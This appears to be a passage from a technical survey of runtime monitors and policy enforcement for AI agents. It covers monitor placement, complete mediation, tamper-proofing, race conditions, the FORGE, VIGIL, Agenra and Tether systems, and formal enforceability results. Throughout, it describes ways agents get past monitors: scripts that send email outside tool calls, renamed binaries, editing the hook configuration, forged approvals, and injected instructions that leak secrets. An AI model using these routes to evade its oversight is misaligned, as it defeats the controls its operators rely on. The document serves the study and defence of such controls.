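A proxy receives the same tool names and arguments as a monitor at dispatch. It also handles the results, which the system in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) uses to remove records and fields before they reach the agent. But a proxy misses every tool built into the agent's application, and it does not observe what a server does while carrying out a call. According to *AgentBound* (2025), many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and inherit all its privileges.

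The third position is underneath the agent and its tools, at the boundary of the operating system or virtual machine. *Kairos* (2026), for instance, puts its monitor on the host computer, where all the agent's input and output passes. A monitor at this level can observe when any program opens a file, starts another program or makes a network connection. The restrictions in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, apply to every process the agent starts, so the agent cannot escape them by launching another program.

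These events don't show what an action is for. A connection to a mail server might be sending a refund notice or leaking data. *AgentSight* (2025) notes that tools that trace the application miss what happens outside its process, while tools that trace system calls cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

### A script that sends email

Suppose the company gives its assistant a general tool, `run_shell(command)`, in addition to `send_email`. The working folder contains a script, `notify.py`, which the assistant wrote earlier and which emails customer details to an outside address. The assistant now makes two calls:

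1. `read_file("customers/ortega.pdf")`
2. `run_shell("python3 notify.py")`

The table shows what each monitor receives at call 2 if it enforces the read-then-send rule and counts only `send_email` as sending at the tool level.

| Position | Events at call 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tool dispatch | The name `run_shell` and the text `python3 notify.py` | The monitor allows the call, and the email leaves |
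| MCP proxy | The same text if a tool server provides the shell, and nothing if the shell is built in | The email leaves |
| Operating system | Python starts, reads the script and tries to connect to a mail server | The monitor can refuse the connection |

The rule fails at the first two positions because the script sends its email without a tool call. A monitor at dispatch could still enforce the rule by treating every shell command as a possible email and blocking the shell once the assistant has read a customer file. But this would also block commands that only sort a list.

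A monitor at the operating system can enforce the rule if it also observed the file read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues generally that a monitor present only where it blocks actions cannot collect the history it needs for its decisions. If `read_file` fetches documents from a remote service, the operating system may register only another network connection. Mail connections are also usually encrypted, so the monitor cannot identify the recipient and would have to block all email after the read, including email to colleagues. It would then be sound but not transparent.

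In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a monitor in the operating system kernel that keeps such a history. It labels each process that reads a protected file, spreads the label to any files and processes that the labeled process influences, and can refuse a connection from anything with the label. To find out how many rules need this kind of monitor, they collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects. They judged that 29% could be decided from a single operating system event and 16% from a sequence of events. Another 38% depended on a file's contents, and 17% concerned matters such as writing style. By this count, a monitor that observes only system events could enforce fewer than half of the rules.

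On its own benchmark, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives. One of these also worked in the kernel but did not explain refusals to the agent, so ActPlane's gain over that one came from its feedback. An agent can evade an ActPlane rule about running `git` by using a program that does the same job under another name, although ActPlane can still observe that program's network connections.

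A company can combine two positions by running the shell in a sandbox with no network access and letting a component outside the sandbox send email that a tool-level monitor has approved. The monitor can read the recipient, and the sandbox blocks the other routes, so together they can enforce the read-then-send rule exactly.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, using a coding agent that had to upload a report in some tasks. In some attacks, planted text instructed the agent to send a secret to the same approved service. They ran two sets of tests, one of 110 runs and one of 300. With the sandbox alone, they observed no harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. Adding a component outside the sandbox to send approved requests restored the legitimate uploads, but the component also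 sent the secrets because its rule checked only the destination.

They then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. The harmless tasks still worked, but two attacks succeeded by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. These were small tests with one model, so they show that the failure can occur but not how often. The read-then-send rule avoids this problem because it forbids outside email regardless of content. The personal-data rule depends on content, so closing the other routes would not be enough to enforce it.

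*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls and network requests and evaluates each one together with the current tool call and the model's reply that led to it. This context could distinguish a script that sends mail from one that sorts a list, but the component that makes the harder decisions is itself a language model and can be wrong.

### Judging a call by its text

A monitor at dispatch can try to recognise dangerous calls from their arguments. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall that does this for 14 agent frameworks. The firewall modifies the libraries an application uses to communicate with its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the application and sends the call to a separate service, the gateway.

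The gateway extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns. The patterns cover seven kinds of danger, such as database commands hidden in a query and paths to password files. The gateway then applies the company's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks based on published techniques, and it blocked all of them. Some attacks hid text in nested arguments. AEGIS found text 9 and 20 levels deep, and it flagged an argument with 50 levels as suspicious because it could not read the whole argument. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries that contained an "or" condition. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with a second or more for a typical model reply.

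The delay figure is good evidence that checking every call is practical. The perfect score is weaker evidence of security, because the attacks came from known categories that the patterns were designed to catch. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested their own dispatch monitor, OATS, more severely by rewriting dangerous commands in 59 ways that left the effect unchanged. OATS recognised 75% of the rewrites, or 52% when each rewriting technique counted equally. It missed all three cases that split "download and run this program" into separate steps, because no single step is dangerous. The email example has a similar problem, because the command `python3 notify.py` doesn't show that the script sends email.

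AEGIS also does not cover calls made outside the modified libraries. If a script contacts the mail server directly, the gateway cannot inspect the call.

### What would make mediation complete

A vendor's claim that every call passes through its proxy is about a deployment, so nobody can verify it by examining the proxy alone. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a system should authorise risky agent actions, but explicitly lists complete mediation among the properties that its specification does not establish. In several incidents during 2026, agents reached systems that their operators believed the agents could not access.

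To justify the claim, a company first has to remove every network path that bypasses the proxy. It can run the agent and all its child processes in an environment whose only outgoing connection leads to the proxy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* notes that hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough, because the agent may still be able to call it.

The monitor should also be the only component that holds the credentials for protected actions. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps passwords or direct connections to its tools and databases. If the assistant's environment contains the key to the payment service, a script can make a transfer without using the `transfer` tool. When only the monitor has the key, the payment service will reject the script's request even if the script can connect.

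Credentials protect payments better than they protect information. Once the assistant has read a customer file, it needs no password to send the contents to a server that an attacker controls. One remedy is to withhold the information from the assistant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agent that needs to send a client's passport to a consulate. A trusted program holds the passport, and the agent can ask the program to send it but never receives its contents.

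Even developers who control the whole system can miscount the paths through it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system with a gateway for tool calls. The system's developer originally claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed a check, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test listed 59 paths, of which 43 passed a check. Complete mediation still held for two groups of paths, including the MCP tools, but six system-call paths had no gate.

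### Finding out what a tool does

Even if every call passes through the monitor, the monitor needs information about what each call will do. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University work on obtaining this information from a tool's code instead of its description. In their example, a tool's description states only that it writes a file, but its code also sends the file's size to a metrics service, which could reveal something about a confidential project.

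Their method has four steps:

1. An analyser examines every path through the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or using the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts restrictions for a particular call, such as "write only in this folder".
3. The analyser checks that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that the tool's code cannot change the restrictions.
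4. At each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the listed effects with the policy, then rejects the call or sends it with suitable restrictions.

The analysis and the sandboxes compensate for each other's weaknesses. The analysis can establish that a tool may write files but not which files, because the path isn't known until the tool is called. A sandbox can check the path then, and if the developer forgets to use a sandbox, the analysis detects the omission.

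Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. One harmful version created a file in the wrong place, another sent undisclosed metrics, and the third published a secret key.

| Arrangement | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox for the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
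| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with sandboxes for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The result supports the design, but it comes from only three scenarios, all chosen by the designers, so it provides little evidence about performance on other tools. The test also supplied a suitable policy for each situation, whereas a real company would have to write its own. A remote server could also show the analyser one program and run another, so a full system needs remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of which code is running.

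This kind of analysis would help with the company assistant's calendar tool that emails invitations. It would show that the tool can use the network, so the monitor could treat it as a possible sender of email. But the analysis does not cover what happens after a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service. The prototype runs shell commands in a temporary copy of the file system and restricts which internet domains they can contact. Restricting domains is a coarse control, because reading a post and publishing one may both involve the same site.

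### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

An agent with a shell may be able to alter its monitor through a normal tool call, whereas an ordinary program usually needs a flaw in the system. Taneja and Weber admit that OATS has this weakness. It runs as a hook, a small program that the agent's software starts before each command, and it doesn't prevent the agent from editing the configuration file that installs the hook. They conclude that OATS only partly meets Anderson's requirement of tamper-proofness and would need protection from the operating system to meet it fully.

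*Ring-0 by Default* traces the weakness to designers treating the model as a cooperative component rather than a possibly hostile program, even though agents, like operating systems, keep memory, configuration and schedules that shape their later behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues protect ActPlane by having a privileged process load the monitor and the company's rules before the agent runs. The agent cannot write to either. It may add rules later, for example to restrict a helper agent, but these can only tighten the company's rules. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore remove at most the rules the agent added.

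The monitor's stored state, including the single bit that the read-then-send rule depends on, needs the same protection, and so do the logs. OATS signs each log entry with a key that the operator holds and links the entry to the previous one, so later edits are detectable. However, this protects only the record of past actions and does not stop the agent from switching the monitor off.

An injected instruction can also forge an approval if the assistant reports its own approvals through an argument such as `approved=true`. The reviewer must therefore send the approval to the monitor through a channel that the assistant cannot write to, and the approval must identify exactly what the reviewer saw. In the design by Wu and colleagues, an approval covers one action with every detail filled in. If the assistant obtains approval to pay Ms Ortega $400 and then changes the recipient, the altered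 transfer needs a new decision.

An attacker can influence some monitors without touching their files, because they take facts from content that outsiders can write. If the company keeps its approved recipients in a spreadsheet that the assistant updates from incoming email, an attacker could join the list by sending a message. Similarly, if the monitor classifies tools by the descriptions their servers supply, a server could describe a tool that sends email as a read-only search. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* avoids one such route by obtaining the agent's identity separately from the call's arguments, so that the arguments cannot be used to select a more lenient policy.

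### Checks that go out of date

Even a tamper-proof monitor that checks every action can approve one based on facts that change before the action takes effect. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) analyses this race condition for agents. It calls a system "split" if it decides on an action and carries it out in separate steps, and "atomic" if it does both in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

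His proof constructs a sequence of events that defeats any split system. Let s be the state in which the monitor allows action a, and let e be an outside event that changes s into a state s* in which a is forbidden. The sequence is

decide a in s → e → carry out a in s*.

The system carries out a forbidden action even though the decision was correct when the monitor made it. In an atomic system, e cannot happen between the decision and the action. Checking again just before the action shortens the gap, but e can still happen after the last check.

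The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and assumes that outside events can happen at any moment and that the monitor cannot delay them. In practice, it helps identify which systems have the gap. Fernandez classifies several widely used policy engines, including Open Policy Agent and Cedar, as split because they return a decision and leave other software to act on it. A proxy that checks a tool call and then forwards it is also split.

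The company can close the gap for the daily cap by locking the day's total in the proxy, provided all relevant transfers pass through it. The proxy needs the lock only while it checks the total and adds the new amount, before it forwards the transfer. If the payment fails, the proxy subtracts the amount.

The personal-data rule is harder to enforce because an administrator can withdraw a recipient's approval after the proxy checks it but before the email is sent. To enforce the rule exactly, the email service must check the approval and send the message in one step, or the withdrawal must wait until emails that have already passed the check are sent.

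Human review lengthens the gap between the check and the action. AEGIS waits up to five minutes for a reviewer, and the relevant facts may change during that time. Fernandez proves that asking a supervisor preserves the guarantee only if the system repeats the check when the supervisor answers and carries out the action in the same step. Wu and colleagues add that each approval should work only once. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one succeeded. Their test kept the approvals in a single program's memory, so it does not show that an outside payment service would behave as reliably.

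Scripts also create a race condition. Even if a monitor reads `notify.py` before it allows the shell command, another process could change the file before Python opens it. After inspecting the file, the monitor has to ensure that Python runs that same copy.

Agents also make checks themselves, such as looking up a free time in a calendar before booking it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks in banking, travel and office work and found a possible race in 56 of them, where a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was unchanged. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found exploitable races in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

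Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector that relied on tool descriptions found 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one tool worked better. It shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second call. In the calendar example, another person could still take the free slot during those 0.07 seconds unless the calendar service checks and books it in a single step.

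## Policy languages and machine-checked monitors for agents (2026)

Once every call reaches the monitor, the monitor still needs the company's rules in a form that a program can evaluate and a record of every past event those rules depend on. One stored bit is enough for the read-then-send rule, but the daily cap requires more.

### Keeping state for the daily cap

Ray models a monitor for such rules as an automaton with a counter for each key. A key is a value or combination of values attached to a call. For the daily cap, the key is a recipient and a day. Every counter starts at zero. As in Schneider's notation for the cap, the monitor allows a transfer if the new total would be at most $1,000, and then updates the counter.

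| Proposed call | Day | Counter before | Sum tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer("Ortega", 600)` | Monday | 0 | 600 | Allowed, counter becomes 600 |
| `transfer("Weber", 500)` | Monday | 0 | 500 | Allowed, counter becomes 500 |
| `transfer("Ortega", 300)` | Monday | 600 | 900 | Allowed, counter becomes 900 |
| `transfer("Ortega", 200)` | Monday | 900 | 1,100 | Blocked, counter stays at 900 |
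| `transfer("Ortega", 200)` | Tuesday | 0 | 200 | Allowed, counter becomes 200 |

With a single counter for all recipients, the monitor would have blocked the transfer to Weber, even though that transfer complies with the rule. Because the day is part of the key, Tuesday's transfer gets a new counter and nothing has to be reset at midnight.

The date has to come from the trusted clock. If the assistant could supply the date as an argument, it could label Monday's last transfer as Tuesday's and start again from zero. The monitor also has to identify recipients by account number. If it used names, "Ortega" and "M. Ortega" would have separate counters and could each receive $1,000.

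Ray also requires amounts to be non-negative whole numbers, since a transfer of −$500 would lower the counter and make room for more payments. The real total can also exceed the cap if the monitor subtracts a payment that seems to have failed, when in fact the payment service moved the money and its reply got lost. The monitor in *Agenra* avoids this by counting each attempt against its usage limits before the tool runs and never reversing the count, so even a failed attempt uses up part of the limit.

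### How four monitors decide a call

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor with rules in Datalog, a language developed for querying databases. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, and links two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one. In this notation, a version of the read-then-send rule is

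```
SawFile(e) :- CustomerFileRead(e).
SawFile(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), SawFile(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), SawFile(a).
```

`:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second line refers to itself, so it follows influence through any number of steps. Before a call runs, FORGE waits until its Datalog engine has received every event the call depends on, then derives all the facts that follow from the rules. It blocks the call if `Deny` follows, allows it if only `Allow` follows, and applies a default if neither does.

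This version forbids only emails that the file may have influenced. The change makes no difference for a single agent, because FORGE treats each of the model's replies as depending on the whole conversation the model received. If two agents work side by side and only one has read the file, the other can still send email outside the company.

The monitor in *VIGIL* keeps an ordered list of events instead of a graph. Its rules select events by action, arguments, output or success, and then restrict their order. The read-then-send rule becomes

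□ ¬(outside email ∧ ♢⁻ customer file read),

where □ means "always" and ♢⁻ means "at some earlier point". VIGIL turns each rule into one condition per event. It passes these conditions and the recorded facts to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. In the refund example, the condition on call 4 is that if it sends an email outside the company, no earlier call read a customer file. The record shows that call 2 did, so the formulas contradict each other. Z3 returns a smallest contradictory set, which identifies call 4 as the call to block.

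VIGIL uses one such query per rule. It can stop a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a precondition, but it checks open obligations only when the run ends. Under the pay-then-confirm rule, it would report a missing confirmation only after the payment had gone through.

Agenra's monitor checks each proposed call against two ordered lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application. Each permission names an action, the resources it covers, any limits on the arguments, and a quota, which is one use by default. For each effect of the call, the monitor takes the first matching permission in each list that still has quota left. It blocks the whole call if either list fails to cover every effect. Other rules check the classification and origin of the data in the call.

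*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks shell commands, whose text may reveal little about what they do. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, traces its system calls and holds its network requests in a proxy. It then translates what it observes into a sequence of 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests; otherwise it discards both.

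To decide whether to allow an action, Tether stores a sensitivity label for each file and network address, a label for the agent's working memory, and the agent's privilege level. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy made the report confidential. Tether would treat the script `notify.py` from the previous section similarly, since it checks what a script tries to send instead of the command that starts it.

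### A correct engine, a correct policy and a true record

The read-then-send rule can fail in any of these systems for three unrelated reasons. The engine may have a bug and allow an email that the written rule forbids. The written rule may omit a case, such as calendar invitations. Or the engine may apply a correct rule to a false record, such as one that lists a script that sent an email only as a shell command. A proof that the engine has no such bug provides no evidence about the other two failures, although a description such as "formally verified" can suggest otherwise.

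Agenra and Tether have the strongest evidence about their engines. Their developers wrote the decision code in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks those proofs. The proofs are about the same definitions that run in the monitor. Sistla and colleagues prove, among other things, that an agent cannot bypass a policy marked as required and that a denied action does not change the monitor's state.

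One theorem in *Agenra* covers rules about where a tool call's argument comes from. For instance, a company may require that the body of an email come from a tool that removes private fields. The theorem guarantees that the engine accepts only a body whose recorded history leads back to that tool, and rejects identical text from any other source. It does not establish that the tool removes every private field.

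Both systems still depend on unproved code, including Lean's compiler and runtime. Agenra also relies on Python software that translates the policy, passes calls to the Lean core and runs the tools, and its proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time. FORGE and VIGIL have no machine-checked proof of their engines. FORGE depends on Soufflé, a general-purpose Datalog engine, and VIGIL depends on Z3, a general-purpose solver. Both rely on written arguments that what the tool evaluates matches the meaning of each rule.

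A correct engine can enforce a policy that does not express what the company intended. Tether lets the policy's author state an invariant separately, for example that an agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file, and prove in Lean that the policy guarantees it. This catches mistakes in a long policy whose rules interact, but only if they violate an invariant the author thought to state.

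*Agenra* examines the mistakes people make when they change a policy. Suppose one permission lets an assistant send a single email to a customer named Weber, and the next lets it send a single email to another customer, Ortega. The assistant can write to both, in either order. The company then widens the first permission to cover either customer. Now an email to Ortega uses up the first permission, so the monitor blocks a legitimate email to Weber afterwards. The assistant can also email Ortega twice, which the company meant to forbid.

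A better rule for choosing which permission a call counts against would not solve the problem in general, because the monitor must choose before it knows which calls will follow. *Agenra* instead identifies policy changes that preserve every sequence of calls the old policy allowed. These include raising a quota, adding permissions at the end of the list and reordering permissions that never cover the same effect. For other changes to finite quotas, Lean can check a proposed matching between the old and new counters. A change that preserves the old sequences is not necessarily safe, because it may also allow new ones. For example, raising the email quota from one to two lets the assistant send a second email.

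A policy is more likely to be wrong when a language model writes the rules. VIGIL uses a model to translate written instructions into its policy language. In one case, the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to a single appointment. Palumbo and colleagues also offer translation by a language model, but they warn that it has no formal guarantee. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

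None of the four systems comes with a proof that its record matches what happened. FORGE's guarantee explicitly assumes this match and complete mediation. FORGE cannot observe a raw network connection that a program opens outside the monitored libraries. It may also make a decision from an incomplete graph if a single operation starts several tasks at once. Agenra assumes that each tool has only the effects its developer declared.

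VIGIL treats anything missing from the record as not having happened. In one of its tests, a script was supposed to check an archive before deleting the original file, but it deleted the file without checking. VIGIL missed the violation because the record showed only that the agent had run the script.

Tether reduces this problem by tracing system calls, but its guarantees then depend on translating those calls correctly into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on many generated inputs but did not prove it correct. When the flow of data is unclear, the translation makes the most cautious assumption. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the second contains data from the first, so it can block harmless work.

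### What the tests measured

The four evaluations tested different things, so their numbers do not rank the systems.

| System | Test | Violations | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 949 attacked and 97 harmless runs, repeated five times | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completed harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs, 72 of them violations | Detected 69 of 72 | Flagged 8 of 80 |
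| Agenra | 51 changes to policies | Certified none of the 30 that lost a workflow | Certified all 21 that preserved workflows |
| Tether | 344 hostile and 1,590 harmless runs on two benchmarks | Blocked every attack it could trace | Flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs it could trace |

The FORGE figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from office, banking and travel tasks. In both conditions, the agent also received a repeated copy of the user's request, a simple defence against such instructions. Palumbo and colleagues also ran a stricter policy on the same engine. It lowered the rate of successful attacks slightly further, to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of the harmless tasks. Usefulness therefore depended far more on the choice of policy than on the engine.

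Blocking calls can also help an agent complete tasks correctly. In a simulated airline help desk, FORGE enforced the airline's rules on bookings and refunds and explained each refusal. Across three models, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse. The gain was concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked at least one call, which suggests the agents used the explanations to correct their mistakes. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

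VIGIL's test contained violations that depend on the order of several calls. A language model that read the whole record detected 48 of the 72 violations and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL found many more violations but raised three more false alarms. Checking the rules took 0.27 seconds per run on average, while drafting them with a language model took about four seconds. A company could draft the rules once, review them and reuse them. In a further 216 runs with published packages of agent instructions and tools, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and its developers confirmed 34 as real violations.

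Tether's perfect score covers only attacks that leave traces Tether can follow. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs that involved background services or databases, where Tether can block access but cannot track the data in detail. They also excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as harmful changes to a program's logic. The result supports the claim that the policy and the translation work together on real coding tasks, but it does not estimate how many attacks Tether would stop at a company.

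Agenra's test covers policy maintenance, not attacks, and Agenra's developers wrote all 51 changes in it. They also certified a quota increase that the developers of an open-source application had made.

### Whether a rule can ever block anything

Even with a correct engine, a company might deploy a rule that never has any effect. Suppose it mistakenly writes the cap to block a transfer only if it is the day's first to a recipient and that recipient has already received more than $1,000 that day. No trace can meet both conditions, so the rule blocks nothing. A useful checking tool would report whether any sequence of calls could violate a given policy.

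Ray proves that no such tool can work for every policy if the policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers with three kinds of instruction. The first adds 1 to a counter. The second tests whether a counter is zero, subtracts 1 if it is not, and continues at a different instruction in each case. The third halts the machine. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts.

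Ray converts any such program into a policy as follows:

1. The policy's automaton has one state for each instruction, and two counters that start at zero.
2. An action called `tick` carries out the current instruction and moves to the next.
3. The state for the halt instruction is the forbidden state.
4. Another action, `safe`, moves from any permitted state to one where everything is permitted from then on, so that some traces always comply.

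After n ticks, the automaton has the same counter values and current instruction as the machine after n steps. Some trace therefore breaks the policy exactly when the machine halts. A tool that could always determine whether the policy can block anything would solve the halting problem for these machines.

The same policy is easy to enforce. At each tick, the monitor carries out one instruction and blocks the tick if it would reach the forbidden state. Similarly, when FORGE enforces a policy, its engine always reaches a verdict on a recorded graph, but Palumbo and colleagues note that checks of a recursive policy before deployment are not always complete.

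Ray also describes a class of policies for which the question is decidable, in PSPACE. Three restrictions on counters make this possible:

- Counters never go down.
- Each test compares a single counter, plus the amount in the current call if necessary, with a fixed number.
- A call that names one recipient can read and change only that recipient's counters.

Components of the policy also must not refer to each other's state. The ban on comparing counters matters because two counters that only increase can simulate one that also decreases. One holds the total added and the other holds the total subtracted, and the simulated counter is zero exactly when the two are equal.

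The daily cap belongs to this class. Ray shows that a checking tool can ignore almost all of the infinitely many possible totals and recipients.

Cap saturation deals with the totals. For a cap of $1,000, the tool replaces each total n with

min(n, 1001).

The value 1,001 stands for every total above the cap. Merging these totals doesn't change the result of any later test, because a total that has passed $1,000 never comes down. The tool also records any single amount above $1,000 as 1,001. If Ms Ortega has received $600 and the assistant proposes $5,000, the tool records the amount as 1,001, gets a sum of 1,601 and stores 1,001. The real sum, $5,600, also exceeds the cap. A counter in whole dollars now has only 1,002 possible values.

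The one-witness argument reduces the search to a single recipient. If a trace breaks the cap, at least one recipient's total exceeds $1,000. Removing the transfers to everyone else leaves a trace that still breaks the cap, because those transfers don't count toward that recipient's total. For example, if all four of Monday's transfers in the table went through, removing the one to Weber would leave $600, $300 and $200 to Ms Ortega, which add up to $1,100. Conversely, a violation with one recipient also violates the full policy. The tool therefore needs to search only the possible histories of one recipient on one day.

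With several counters, the number of combinations can grow exponentially with policy length, but the tool can search them while storing only one at a time, which keeps the problem in PSPACE. Ray gives written proofs. A program also compared the full and simplified counters for caps up to three, but Ray describes this as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

Subtracting failed payments from the total would let the counter go down, which would put the cap outside this class. Ray's method would then no longer apply, though the rule might still be decidable.

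### The verdict on the daily cap

A monitor can enforce the daily cap exactly. The cap is a safety property, and each decision takes one addition and one comparison. By Ray's theorem about gates, the monitor never needs to hold a call. The guarantee requires every transfer to pass through the monitor. It also requires a trusted clock, one identifier per recipient, non-negative amounts, and a lock on the total while the monitor checks and updates it.

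Yet none of the four systems offers the cap as a ready-made rule. VIGIL's language cannot add amounts, and Tether stores labels instead of sums. FORGE could probably express the cap, but its rules have no built-in notion of time, so whoever writes the policy would have to manage the dates. Agenra counts uses, not dollars. A company using it could allow four transfers of at most $250 each to Ms Ortega, which limits her to $1,000 within one task. But this would block her $400 refund, and a second task on the same day would start with a new quota.

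## Irreversible calls, held effects and duties to act (2026)

A monitor can enforce the daily cap by refusing any transfer that would exceed it. The pay-then-confirm rule is harder to enforce because the company may be unable to get the money back if the confirmation never comes. A monitor's options for enforcing such a rule depend on whether it must allow or refuse each proposed call immediately or can hold the call.

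### What a gate can enforce

A gate must respond to a proposed call immediately. In Ray's model, it allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. The decision depends on the proposed call, the calls that have already taken effect and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file is a customer file. The run continues after a block, so the agent can propose something else.

Call a finite trace a good prefix of a policy P if at least one of its continuations satisfies P. Ray's theorem covers every P that at least one trace satisfies. A gate can enforce P, soundly and with a transparent output after every step, if and only if

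- P is a safety property, and
- the gate's state is sufficient to recognise the good prefixes of P.

One bit of state is enough for the read-then-send rule. The daily cap needs counters, because a gate that could only store and compare values could not add up the transfers. If the gate may be any program, the second condition requires only that a program can decide, given the facts, whether a finite trace is a good prefix.

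The theorem assumes that the gate's facts are always true, whereas a real monitor may depend on a fallible judge to determine whether an email contains personal data. It also assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world, which leaves out any delay or retries that follow. The model contains only actions that the gate can block, so it does not cover the 60-second freeze, which can be violated just by time passing.

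### Why only safety properties qualify

Suppose P meets both conditions. The gate tracks the trace so far and blocks any call after which no continuation would satisfy P. A trace can violate a safety property only by reaching such a point, so the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because every prefix of a compliant trace has a continuation that satisfies P, so the gate never blocks a call in a compliant trace.

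Now suppose that a gate enforces P but P is not a safety property. Then some trace x violates P even though every finite prefix of x has a compliant continuation. For the pay-then-confirm rule, x could be one payment followed by endless calls to `read_inbox()`. Suppose the assistant proposes the calls of x in order. For any number n, some compliant trace begins with the first n calls of x, and transparency requires the gate to allow every call in that trace. The gate receives the same first n calls when the assistant proposes x, so it allows them then too. Since this holds for every n, the gate allows all of x, and its output violates P.

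The final step of the proof works if "sound" means that the output itself satisfies P, as Ligatti and colleagues define it. Ray calls a gate sound if every prefix of its output can be extended to a compliant trace. The two definitions are equivalent for safety properties. But every prefix of x can be extended to a compliant trace, so a gate that lets x through would be sound under Ray's definition.

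Finally, a gate that enforces P can recognise the good prefixes. To test a finite trace, we run it through a copy of the gate and reject it at the first call the copy does not allow. A good prefix passes because it is part of a compliant trace, which the gate must leave unchanged. Any other trace has a first call after which no continuation complies, and a sound gate must stop that call.

Letting the gate choose at random does not help, because a gate that must be sound and transparent with probability one allows each call of x with probability one, and therefore all of x.

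Substitution also does not let a gate enforce more policies, because the argument depends only on the gate's behaviour on compliant traces, where a transparent gate must not change anything. Substitution can still reduce the value lost when a fallible gate wrongly stops compliant calls. If the gate stops a fraction α of these calls, and each substitute loses at most a fraction ℓ of the original call's value, the average loss falls from α to at most ℓα. Ray treats a human reviewer in the same way, but only one who always returns a call that keeps the trace compliant, so the theorem does not cover reviewers who make mistakes.

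### What waiting adds

The pay-then-confirm rule shows the difference between a gate and an edit automaton. A gate must decide on `transfer("Ortega", 400)` before the confirmation can arrive. Allowing the call or substituting an equivalent payment risks an unconfirmed payment, while blocking the call or substituting a different action may alter a compliant trace.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule by buffering the payment until the confirmation arrives. It can also enforce every policy that a gate can, so gates are strictly weaker.

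Ray attributes the difference to irreversibility, which removes the power to delay an action and release it later. This is true only after the payment has been sent. Before then, the payment is still reversible. The gate fails because it must decide immediately, whereas a monitor that can store the payment can delay sending it.

### Deciding before an effect becomes irreversible

*Kairos* presents a monitor that uses this interval. It is designed for coding agents and requires no changes to them. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine with its tools, memory and any programs it starts. It can affect the outside world only through three channels: a shared project folder, the network, and a terminal that carries the user's task and the agent's answer. Whether the agent acts through a tool call or a script, its actions reach the monitor as the same file operations and network requests.

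This isolation boundary provides three guarantees, which its designers call confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

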